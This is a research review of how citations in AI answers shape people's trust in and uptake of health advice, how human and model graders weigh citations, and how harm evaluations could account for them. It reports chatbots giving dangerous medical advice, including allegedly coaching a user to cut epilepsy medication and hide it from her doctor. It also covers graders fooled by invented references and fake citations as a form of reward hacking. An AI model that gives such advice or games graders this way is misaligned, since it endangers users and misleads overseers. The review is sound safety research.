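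A third experiment tested something closer to a citation. Another 100 people saw a label at the start that attributed all the answers to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The doctor label made people trust accurate AI answers more but had no detectable effect on their trust in inaccurate ones. If a link to a hospital worked the same way, it would increase trust in accurate answers more than in inaccurate ones. But with about 33 people per label, the experiment is weak evidence that attributing an inaccurate answer to an expert doesn't make people trust it more.

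People rejected wrong advice much more firmly in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The survey asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about five common health problems. The researchers judged ten of the chatbot's answers accurate and five inaccurate. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to follow the advice averaged about 5.1 for the accurate answers and 3.1 for the inaccurate ones.

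The table shows the five inaccurate answers.

| Problem | Intended tone | Share who thought the answer accurate | Average willingness to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 35.7% | 3.71 |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27.0% | 3.75 |
| Rash | Confident | 21.7% | 2.87 |
| Child with a high fever | Confident | 17.4% | 2.54 |
| Heartburn | Confident | 11.3% | 2.44 |

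The headache answer blamed eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water. More than a third of participants thought this was accurate. The heartburn answer said to ignore the problem because heartburn is never dangerous, and few participants believed it.

Tone probably doesn't explain why the tentative wrong answers appeared more convincing than the confident ones. Participants rated the tentative answers as sounding about as confident as the others. Each answer also concerned a different problem, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. The difference more likely came from the answers' content, since eye strain is a plausible cause of a headache, while most people have heard that some symptoms should never be ignored.

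Plausibility may also explain why accuracy mattered so much more in this survey than in Shekar and colleagues' study. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI system to write inaccurate answers on purpose, and some were blatantly wrong. The GPT-3 errors in Shekar and colleagues' study were unintentional. An assistant's errors in everyday use are more like those, so the smaller effect of accuracy in that study is probably the better guide to how people respond to them.

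Seven of the 15 answers carried a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion. Depending on the answer, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and between 41% and 88% when there wasn't. The two sets of answers differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers. But for every answer with a disclaimer, at least 11% of participants did not say they would seek a second opinion.

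Denecke and Gabarron used two language models to summarize participants' optional comments. One theme was that chatbots should link to reliable resources. So at least some people want citations in medical answers, but the survey doesn't show whether they would open the links or simply feel reassured by them.

### The same claim as an article, a chat or a forum thread

The format of a text affects whether people notice that a claim is false, which in turn affects whether they act on it. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts. Two were true, including one explaining that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted drinking one's own urine as a therapy and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure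 don't need medication.

Each participant saw all four texts as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT, or a discussion forum thread. The researchers kept the length, structure and content as similar as they could. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| AI conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
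| Forum thread | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no significant difference to the true texts. The false ones gained about 0.4 points when they appeared as an AI conversation instead of an article, which nearly halved the gap between true and false texts. In standard deviations, this gain is about six times the effect of links on trust in Li and Aral's experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and scales, but it suggests that presenting an answer as a conversation could matter more than adding links to it.

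The forum raised the credibility of false texts even more than the AI did, so the effect does not require an AI. The conversational style may not explain all of it, because the forum version also had voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise, while the article had a photograph. The false texts stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every format. Someone who rates urine therapy at 2.56 instead of 2.17 is less sure that it is nonsense, but is still far from trying it. Claims that start out more plausible would need a smaller increase in credibility before people acted on them.

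In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults identical advice attributed to a nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and asked how credible it was and whether the patient should take it. People found the advice more credible when it came from the human nurse. But whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more, especially when the stakes were high. In the high-stakes case, which concerned chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

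All of this advice was accurate, so the experiment didn't test harmful answers directly. But it suggests that people are warier of a chatbot that tells them to stay home with chest pain than of one that sends them to hospital. This wariness protects them from false reassurance about well-known symptoms, but not from a wrong answer that matches what they expect. It may be weaker in people who distrust doctors. Landrum and colleagues found that participants more skeptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent.

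### What people say they did

The largest study of what people do after an AI advises them comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the AI's advice.

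In the groups that discussed a personal problem, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, where the model gave tips about hobbies, 59.5% said they had. Most participants therefore reported following the advice in both cases, though the share was 16 percentage points higher for personal problems. Some may have said yes because it seemed the expected answer, or counted something they were going to do anyway.

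Whether people followed the advice did not depend much on what was at stake. The researchers had a language model grade how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found no detectable relationship between these grades and whether people followed it. Even in the groups with the highest stakes, more than 60% said they had followed the advice. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had, the lowest rate for any level of severity, so people may have been somewhat more careful with their worst problems.

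These results can't show that people follow harmful advice, because the researchers filtered it out. A second model checked every message, and the system rewrote any that looked harmful before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. If they had followed it as often as people followed advice in general, about 17 would have acted on it. The number could be lower, since harmful advice may be easier to recognize or harder to carry out.

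The trial gives some support to studies that measure only intentions. Participants who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report weeks later that they had. This makes the ratings from Shekar and colleagues' participants, who imagined being patients, more informative, though the trial relied on self-reports for both intentions and actions.

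Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing the model to be safe or to give concrete advice, the other two features tested, made no detectable difference. The trial did not include source links, but since personal information added only four points, it would be surprising if links added much more.

One conversation may not reveal much about people who use an assistant every day. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People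 adopted badly justified advice less often. So readers do respond to the reasons given with advice, but they can't judge the quality of a cited source without opening it.

### From what the model knows to what people decide

People who consult an AI don't necessarily end up with the AI's answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people to identify the condition in medical scenarios and choose a course of action. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use one of three language models and let the control group use any source they liked.

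| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Bean and colleagues attribute the failure to the interaction between people and models. A person may leave out an important symptom, the model may list several possibilities, or the person may pick the wrong one. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

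Most of the models' knowledge about conditions did not make it into the participants' answers. For courses of action, the loss was only about 12 points, because the models themselves were often wrong. Choosing a course of action is closer to acting on an answer than identifying a condition is, and both better models and better conversations would help with that choice.

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three quarters of people said they followed the AI's advice, but that trial measured something different from this one. People can sincerely report following advice even if they misunderstood it, or if the model gave it because they had described their problem badly. It is also easier to follow a suggestion to go for a walk each morning than to extract a diagnosis from a long conversation.

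Harmful answers may lose less of their influence than accurate ones by the time a person makes a decision. Correct medical advice often depends on details, such as which of two similar symptoms a person has. Some of the most harmful advice, such as to take two tablets or wait until Monday, is so simple that even someone who reads it carelessly can follow it.

Citations might help someone who can't choose between several possible conditions by linking to a page about the right one, but they might also give that person more pages to misread. The trial compared models with other sources of information, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

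### Injuries after AI health advice

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-documented example, that of a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide, obtained online, in place of salt. He then came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital, but recovered.

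His doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what answer he got or whether it cited anything. From the dates, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors suspect that what he read was about uses such as cleaning.

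If that is right, the harmful answer may not have been false. Bromide does replace chloride for some purposes, so someone who checked a citation to a chemistry page would have found the statement confirmed, with no hint that the substitution is dangerous in food. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded to questions about the case by pointing to its terms of service.

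Other cases come from lawsuits, whose claims no court has yet decided. In October 2026, the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle sued OpenAI after she died of a seizure. They allege that ChatGPT coached her to reduce her epilepsy medication. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by 2025 she was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week and regarded it as a friend. When she asked about cutting pills without telling her doctor, ChatGPT called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Several medical professionals told the *New York Times* they had never heard of the term.

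גואטה (2026), in *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), adds that the parents accuse the chatbot of telling her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue with it even while she was having seizures. OpenAI replied that newer versions are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention.

The remark about what doctors tolerate appeals to medical authority without naming anyone. A citation would have given her a page to check, but it could also have made the term look established. Someone who has come to see the chatbot as a friend may also have little interest in checking.

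In July 2026 a former pastor in Florida also sued OpenAI, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms he had before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. Another man alleges in a lawsuit that the company broke California law when ChatGPT advised him on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

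No one has established whether the answers in these cases carried citations, so the cases are not evidence for or against an effect of citations. Even a complete record of a conversation with links would not show whether the links made a difference, because nobody can know what the person would have done without them. The cases do show that people sometimes go to considerable trouble to follow an AI's suggestions. The man in the first case ordered an unusual chemical and ate it for months. The cases can't show how common this is, since people who ignored bad advice, or followed it without harm, don't appear in medical journals or lawsuits.

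### Accurate information for someone who means harm

Nobody has directly tested whether citations help people who want accurate information in order to hurt someone else. Several trials have tested more broadly whether access to a language model helps untrained people do things that could be misused.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. People with models did slightly better on most individual tasks, but not significantly so.

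Models helped much more when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, as in Bean and colleagues' medical scenarios. Anthropic reported a smaller trial in 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4, in which participants wrote plans. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

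Together, these trials suggest that the models of 2025 improved people's written answers more than their practical work. Current models are considerably more capable, so the laboratory result may already be out of date. All three trials varied access to a model as a whole, and none compared a model with citations to the same model without them.

Citations could plausibly help someone act on a harmful answer. Novices struggle with long procedures mainly because they can't tell which parts of an answer are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' quiz, people with sources were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That ability protects patients, but it would be just as useful to someone planning to hurt others. The benefit could also be larger than it seems, because errors compound across steps. If an answer gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is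 35%. If checking sources corrects half of the errors, the chance rises to 60%.

People with a strong motive would probably also check sources more often than the average Google user. An interface that encouraged everyone to open the sources would protect some people from wrong advice but help others do harm.

How much this matters depends on what else can go wrong. If only one person in ten has the practical skill to carry out a correct procedure, the chance of success in the example rises from 3.5% to 6%. In the laboratory trial, nearly everyone failed with or without a model, which suggests that skill was the greater obstacle for its participants. Some tasks, such as finding where someone lives, do not have this obstacle because they take no skill.

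The opposing argument is that citations add little because the sources are already public. An assistant that searches the web can only link to pages that a search engine can find, and the answer itself gives a person the terms to search for. A citation saves them that search, but it may not do so reliably because answers often misreport the pages they cite.

This argument is weaker when applied to the answer as a whole. The control groups in all three trials had access to public information through the internet, yet people with models did far better on written tasks. Novices evidently benefit a lot from having public information selected and combined for them. A citation helps a little in the same way, because it singles out one page among thousands as the one to read.

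The link itself can also be the harmful part. An assistant might decline to state a private person's address but cite a public page that lists it, giving the address to a stalker who had failed to find it. Removing the citation would then remove most of the harm, but it would remove almost none if the answer already gave the full address.

For most requests, the argument from public availability seems the stronger of the two, because the person already has the answer and can search for confirmation. It is least convincing for long procedures, where a novice would have to find and judge many pages, and for answers that leave out the crucial detail but link to it. Neither argument considers that citations might persuade an undecided person that a method is real and worth trying. Trust ratings from the general public can't measure that effect.

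## How citations sway the people and models that grade answers

Leaderboards rank AI assistants by how often graders prefer their answers. Developers train new models to write answers that graders prefer, and safety researchers use graders to label answers as harmful or safe. Some graders are people, but many are language models, which can grade far more answers for much less money. If graders prefer answers with links regardless of what the linked pages contain, harmful answers with links could rise in the rankings, training could produce more of them, and safety tests could miss some.

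Ordinary users tend to vote for answers with more citations, though nobody has shown that the citations are the reason. Experts who can open the sources are less swayed by citations. Model graders often pick a wrong answer over a right one if the wrong one has invented references, but graders asked which answer is safer have not shown the same weakness.

### Votes by ordinary users

Much of the evidence on ordinary users comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Visitors to a website asked whatever they liked. Two anonymous assistants with web search answered side by side, with clickable citations, and visitors could vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both. The site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

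The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each assistant a strength score and assumes that one's chance of beating another depends on the difference between their scores. The model can also include a feature of the answers, such as the number of citations. The feature's coefficient is positive if answers with more of it win more often than the assistants' strengths would predict.

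The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, one more unit of citations on the study's normalized scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334. Longer answers usually contain more citations, and the citation analysis doesn't appear to control for length, so some of the apparent effect of citations may come from length. Citations mattered most when users asked for an analysis. They had no significant effect when users asked for guidance, such as help with debugging, where users can often test the answer themselves.

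For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also collected the cited pages and had a language model judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with winning, with coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273. Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes.

These results are correlational, as the researchers state. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of both kinds, and users may have liked the extra claims rather than the citations. That would fit the persuasion experiments in which conversations with more factual claims changed more minds. Some irrelevant citations would also have been hard to spot, because the cited page covered a related topic or the claim differed only slightly from what the page said. Contradictions may have been too rare to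 produce a clear result; they were rare in Xu and colleagues' audit of Google.

Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often than others, and answers that cited social media or community blogs won slightly more often, so a respectable source did not guarantee votes. Citations were not decisive either. One strong model that the researchers entered without web search still won 90 of the 216 contests that had a winner.

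### Votes by experts

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found a different pattern among specialists. They analyzed 12,249 votes by 102 researchers who compared AI answers to scientific questions on the site SciArena and had access to the cited sources. When an answer's number of citations relative to the competing answer rose by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same rise in the variety of its sources increased the chance by 1.8 points.

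The measure of variety is Shannon entropy:

variety = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer with four citations has a variety of 2 if each goes to a different paper and 0 if they all go to the same one. Because the analysis holds variety constant, the result for citation count mostly concerns answers that cite the same few sources repeatedly, and it doesn't mean that experts dislike additional sources. If an answer that cites four different papers adds citations to four new ones, its count rises from 4 to 8 and its variety from 2 to 3, and these two changes have opposite effects.

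*SciArena* (2025), the site creators' own analysis, did not include variety and found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations (0.039). It also reports coefficients of 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones. The result for irrelevant or contradicting citations contrasts more sharply with Search Arena than the result for citation count does, because researchers tended to vote against answers with such citations, while the public in Search Arena tended to vote for answers with irrelevant ones.

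| | Search Arena | SciArena votes, analyzed by Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Visitors to a public website | 102 researchers |
| Questions | Anything the visitor wanted to ask | Scientific questions |
| Sources for the two answers | Each assistant ran its own search | Both assistants received the same documents |
| Main adjustments | Strength of the assistants | Assistants, question type, length, content, and variety and age of sources |
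| Answers with more citations | Won more often | Won less often |

Expertise probably explains part of the difference, but the other differences in the table matter too. An answer with more citations may contain more information when each assistant runs its own search, but extra citations are less likely to add information when both assistants start from the same documents.

A smaller set of votes supports the idea that experts pay attention to citations. In ResearchQA, a set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, Hou and colleagues again found that variety helped and repetition hurt. The annotators also penalized answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, and answers lost 10.1 points when mismatches rose by one standard deviation. Appearances can also sway experts. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that people who compared AI-written literature reviews seemed to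 associate frequent references with expertise, although they disliked seeing many packed into one paragraph.

### How model graders weigh citations

Hou and colleagues also gave the SciArena comparisons to four language models, which had no access to the sources. Three were general-purpose models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation rise in each feature added to an answer's chance of winning. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

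| Grader | More varied sources | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* |
| Qwen3 | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 |

All four models favored variety in citations roughly three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. This is a problem because variety is easy to fake. An assistant could score higher with these graders by spreading its citations over more pages, and the graders could not check whether those pages supported its claims. In ResearchQA, however, the models did not favor variety more strongly than the experts did, and none of the four significantly penalized mismatched references.

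Shuffling the words in the titles of an answer's references, or changing the references' publication years, made all four models less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the models. These models could therefore accept a reference that looks correct but links to the wrong page.

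Labels can sway graders even without a reference. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested the effect of swapping labels between two answers. GPT-4o favored answers labeled as new over ones labeled as old, and on one set of questions its strongest authorship bias involved the label "Expert".

### Invented references on wrong answers

Experiments on authority bias add an invented reference to an answer and check whether the grader's verdict changes. An early one, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested six models on pairs of answers. ChatGPT changed its verdict 9.4% of the time when it judged an unaltered pair again, but 33.8% when one answer had gained a fake citation. The figures were 8.5% and 13.5% for Claude 3.5, and 14.4% and 15.4% for GPT-4 Turbo. They include changes in either direction, so not every change favored the answer with the citation. Fake web addresses swayed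 the models less than fake books or quotations, which is mildly reassuring for AI search.

Fake citations and scholarly jargon still sway newer models. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 500 questions with a right and a wrong answer and had a language model add invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is close to chance.

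The researchers did not report how the graders would have done without the invented references. But they built another test from the same source of questions, in which the wrong answers merely sounded more certain than the right ones. The three models were correct between 92% and 99% of the time on that test, so they could evidently recognize most of the right answers. The references may not fully explain the lower scores, because the jargon could also have swayed the graders, and Yin and colleagues describe their method as making right answers worse as well as wrong ones better.

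Adding a warning about this bias to Claude's instructions raised its accuracy to 90.6%, and asking Claude to review its own verdict raised it to 84.4%. The reviews often failed. Claude typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its original verdict for the wrong answer was unbiased because that answer was relevant to the question.

Citations can make a model more or less accurate on false claims, depending on the model. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real citations, invented citations or none. Invented citations reduced errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points in three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Three others did slightly worse, and one barely changed.

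This skepticism extended to true claims. Adding an invented citation to a true claim made all seven models more likely to misjudge it, by 3.2 to 22.3 points, and even real citations increased errors in six of them. Some models seem to become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, without getting better at telling true from false. Many of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so doubting them was often reasonable. Such a grader would catch more harmful falsehoods but also reject more sound advice.

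A claim's source also affects whether models favor it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, so that the models' training data could not supply the answer. All 13 favored a fact with a named source over one without. Most favored government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. But repeating a fact from a less credible source could reverse the preference. A model might therefore choose a false claim that appears on several unreliable websites over a true one from a single reliable site.

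### Fabricated evidence

In *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the evidence itself is fabricated, not just a reference to it. They had GPT-4.1 distort real news stories into 4,800 false claims and write evidence for each, such as expert statements and leaked reports. The model then criticized and rewrote the evidence over several rounds, removing anything that conflicted with well-known facts. Human experts judged 89.5% of the final evidence credible.

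Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The refined fabricated evidence raised these scores by an average of 93.0%, though that percentage is hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 to 3.91, from disbelief to belief. The models' accuracy at spotting these false claims fell by between 43.8% and 82.5% of its original level. First drafts of the evidence had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more skeptical of the subtler claims, so the effect depended heavily on the quality of the fabrication.

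Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for advice on 800 questions that a worried reader might ask, such as whether to get vaccinated. Adding the evidence also changed 29% of these suggestions, replacing some cautious ones, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier ones.

Since every claim was false, the study can't show whether the models would have responded differently to genuine evidence. A grader whose judgments never changed in response to evidence would be useless for judging new information. But the results suggest a limit to how much reading the cited pages helps a model grader. A false but polished page could make the grader, like a human reader, more confident in a harmful answer.

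### When graders' mistakes become training

Developers increasingly use model graders to supply the rewards in training, so an assistant can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that this is one reason models invent references. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to a grader that doesn't check, so training could reward both equally. The more common explanation is that models invent references because they don't know the real ones. The two explanations are compatible but make different predictions. If graders' rewards are part of the cause, a model should invent more references after this kind of training than before it, even when real ones are easy to find.

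*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined long research reports written by 14 models. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest part of the citations. More searching made accuracy worse, while the links looked as good as before. Training that rewards appearances could produce this pattern, but it may also arise because finding a page on the right topic is easier than reporting its contents correctly.

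Graders that check the sources also differ from each other. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight model graders on 1,248 decisions about whether a cited source was relevant and supported the claim. Cheaper models scored about as well overall as expensive ones, but graders with similar overall scores differed substantially in how often they passed bad citations or failed good ones. When a grader is used in training, passing bad citations rewards unsupported claims, and failing good ones makes the trained model less likely to cite sources that would help readers.

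### Scoring harmful answers

In most of these experiments, graders judged which answer was better or whether a claim was true. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two answers was safer. The prompts covered misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harmful content. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one included a statement that it drew on Wikipedia and academic research, and a link to a made-up source. The researchers counted a tie as the correct verdict.

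No grader significantly preferred the copy with the source, and about half marked it down. One of them, Command R, chose the copy without it more often, by a net 48 percentage points. In a more realistic test with answers from two different models, adding the source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points. Other features could easily sway the graders. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, nearly always judged an answer safer if it began with an apology.

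Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat any reaction to the fake source as an error, because they consider the source irrelevant to safety. But if a citation makes misinformation more convincing, the cited version is more dangerous, and a grader is right to mark it down. We can't tell from the experiment whether the graders reacted for that reason. Every answer cited the same fake source, a site about online safety, and some graders may have found it odd. The models were also from 2024 or earlier.

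Citations may therefore hide harm or exaggerate it, depending on what the grader has to decide. Checking health answers for mistakes is closer to the task in Yin and colleagues' experiment, where invented references helped wrong answers win. Suppose a grader doing this catches 95% of wrong answers without citations but only 80% of those with them. If two assistants each give 100 wrong answers, the grader will find 95 mistakes from the one that doesn't cite sources and 80 from the one that does. The assistant that cites sources will look safer, although both made the same number of mistakes. Readers may also trust its wrong answers slightly more, if the small increases in trust ratings carry over to harmful answers. A grader that marks down any answer with a dubious source would instead exaggerate the harm.

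The experiments on correctness tested whether invented references make wrong answers pass as right, so they provide little evidence about accurate answers that help someone hurt others. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test is more relevant, but its main results combine all five kinds of content. A grader that reads only the text could also mistake an answer for a refusal when the harmful part, such as a private address, is on the linked page.

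## How evaluations of harm can measure the effect of citations

Citations can make an answer more or less harmful without changing the rest of its text, because they can change how many people act on it. Most published safety tests can't detect this effect because they score only what an answer contains, and even a grader unaffected by citations would miss it. The few tests that measure human behavior have not varied citations.

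### What current evaluations record

Health benchmarks are among the most detailed tests of wrong advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) builds one from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. It has 100 cases and 1,000 variants with altered details. For each case, specialists rated about 40 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by whether the benefits outweigh the harms and how serious a wrong decision would be. An automated grader lists the actions an AI recommends and compares them with these ratings.

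In tests that ran until June 2026, Wu and colleagues found that 20 language models and four clinical tools gave advice that could cause severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. The four tools, which search medical sources before they answer, had the lowest error rates. The researchers did not evaluate the tools' citations. Citations probably had little influence on the scores, since the grader checks the actions in each answer against a fixed list instead of giving an overall impression.

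The scores describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, so they can't detect a change in how much of the advice people follow. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test, and a doctor might think of the test anyway. In a randomized experiment, 101 physicians wrote plans for the same cases with and without access to AI. Access improved their plans, but they left out many of the AI's good recommendations.

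*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a panel of language models to score 2,849 medical answers for several kinds of harm, with 35 scores per answer. One reason to use a panel is that single models disagree. In an earlier study by Nasser, agreement between models on absolute scores was 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Averaging many scores reduces the effect of random disagreement. But if most of the models favor answers with references, as several graders in the experiments on correctness did, the average will too.

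AI companies publish their own tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's responses and actions complied with safety policies in difficult conversations. These tests don't measure what users do afterwards.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) comes closer to testing cited answers. Deep research is an assistant that browses the web and writes long reports with citations. To test it on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, OpenAI asked people to provoke unsafe responses and then rank several models' responses by safety. They ranked deep research as safer than GPT-4o in 59.2% of comparisons and safer than o3-mini in 45.4%. All the models could browse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. The card also doesn't state whether the people ranking the responses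 saw citations.

The companies have often tested persuasion on simulated targets. In one test, OpenAI examined whether deep research could manipulate GPT-4o into donating money in a game. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of influence campaigns in which a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

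In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bad search result leads to a bad answer. They planted one unreliable page among real search results for each of 300 harmless questions. A language model then judged whether each answer contained a harmful consequence specified in advance. GPT-4.1-mini with a simple search setup did worst, giving such an answer in 90.5% of attempts. The judge received the question and the answer but not the pages, so it could not assess whether a reader who opened them would have found reasons for doubt.

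Only one of these evaluations of AI models recorded choices by members of the public. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a policy question, one of two investments or one of two dietary supplements. A control group read cards that favored one side. Participants then decided whether to give up part of a bonus payment, for instance to donate to a campaign group or to try the supplement.

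The results suggest that scoring a model's text is a poor substitute for measuring people's behavior. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative tactics when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when it was only given a goal. Yet the version with manipulative instructions was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or actions. Beliefs were not a reliable guide to actions either. In the health experiments, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but it had no significant effect on whether people gave up money for the supplement.

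The sources given on the control cards may have affected the results, although the experiments did not test citations. The cards presented their arguments as summaries of top Google results in the policy experiments, analysts' views in the investment experiments and focus group reviews in the health experiments. The health cards were unusually persuasive, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more than the other sources did.

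| Evaluation | Search | Citations | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | On in four clinical tools | Not evaluated | Actions the AI recommended |
| OpenAI, deep research | On for all models in the test of risky advice | Unclear whether people saw them | Rankings of responses by safety |
| Dong and colleagues | On, with one planted page | Judge did not receive the pages | Whether an answer contained a specified harm |
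| Seo and colleagues | On | Scored against the cited pages | Citation support and suitability |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | People's beliefs and choices |

### Rate, uptake and severity

The harm to expect from an assistant depends on three quantities:

expected harm per question = rate of harmful answers × uptake per harmful answer × severity

Text benchmarks measure how often a model gives harmful answers, and some also measure how severe those answers are. Search can change how often harmful answers appear, while citations can change how often people accept them. A company that adds both could therefore improve its benchmark score and still cause more harm.

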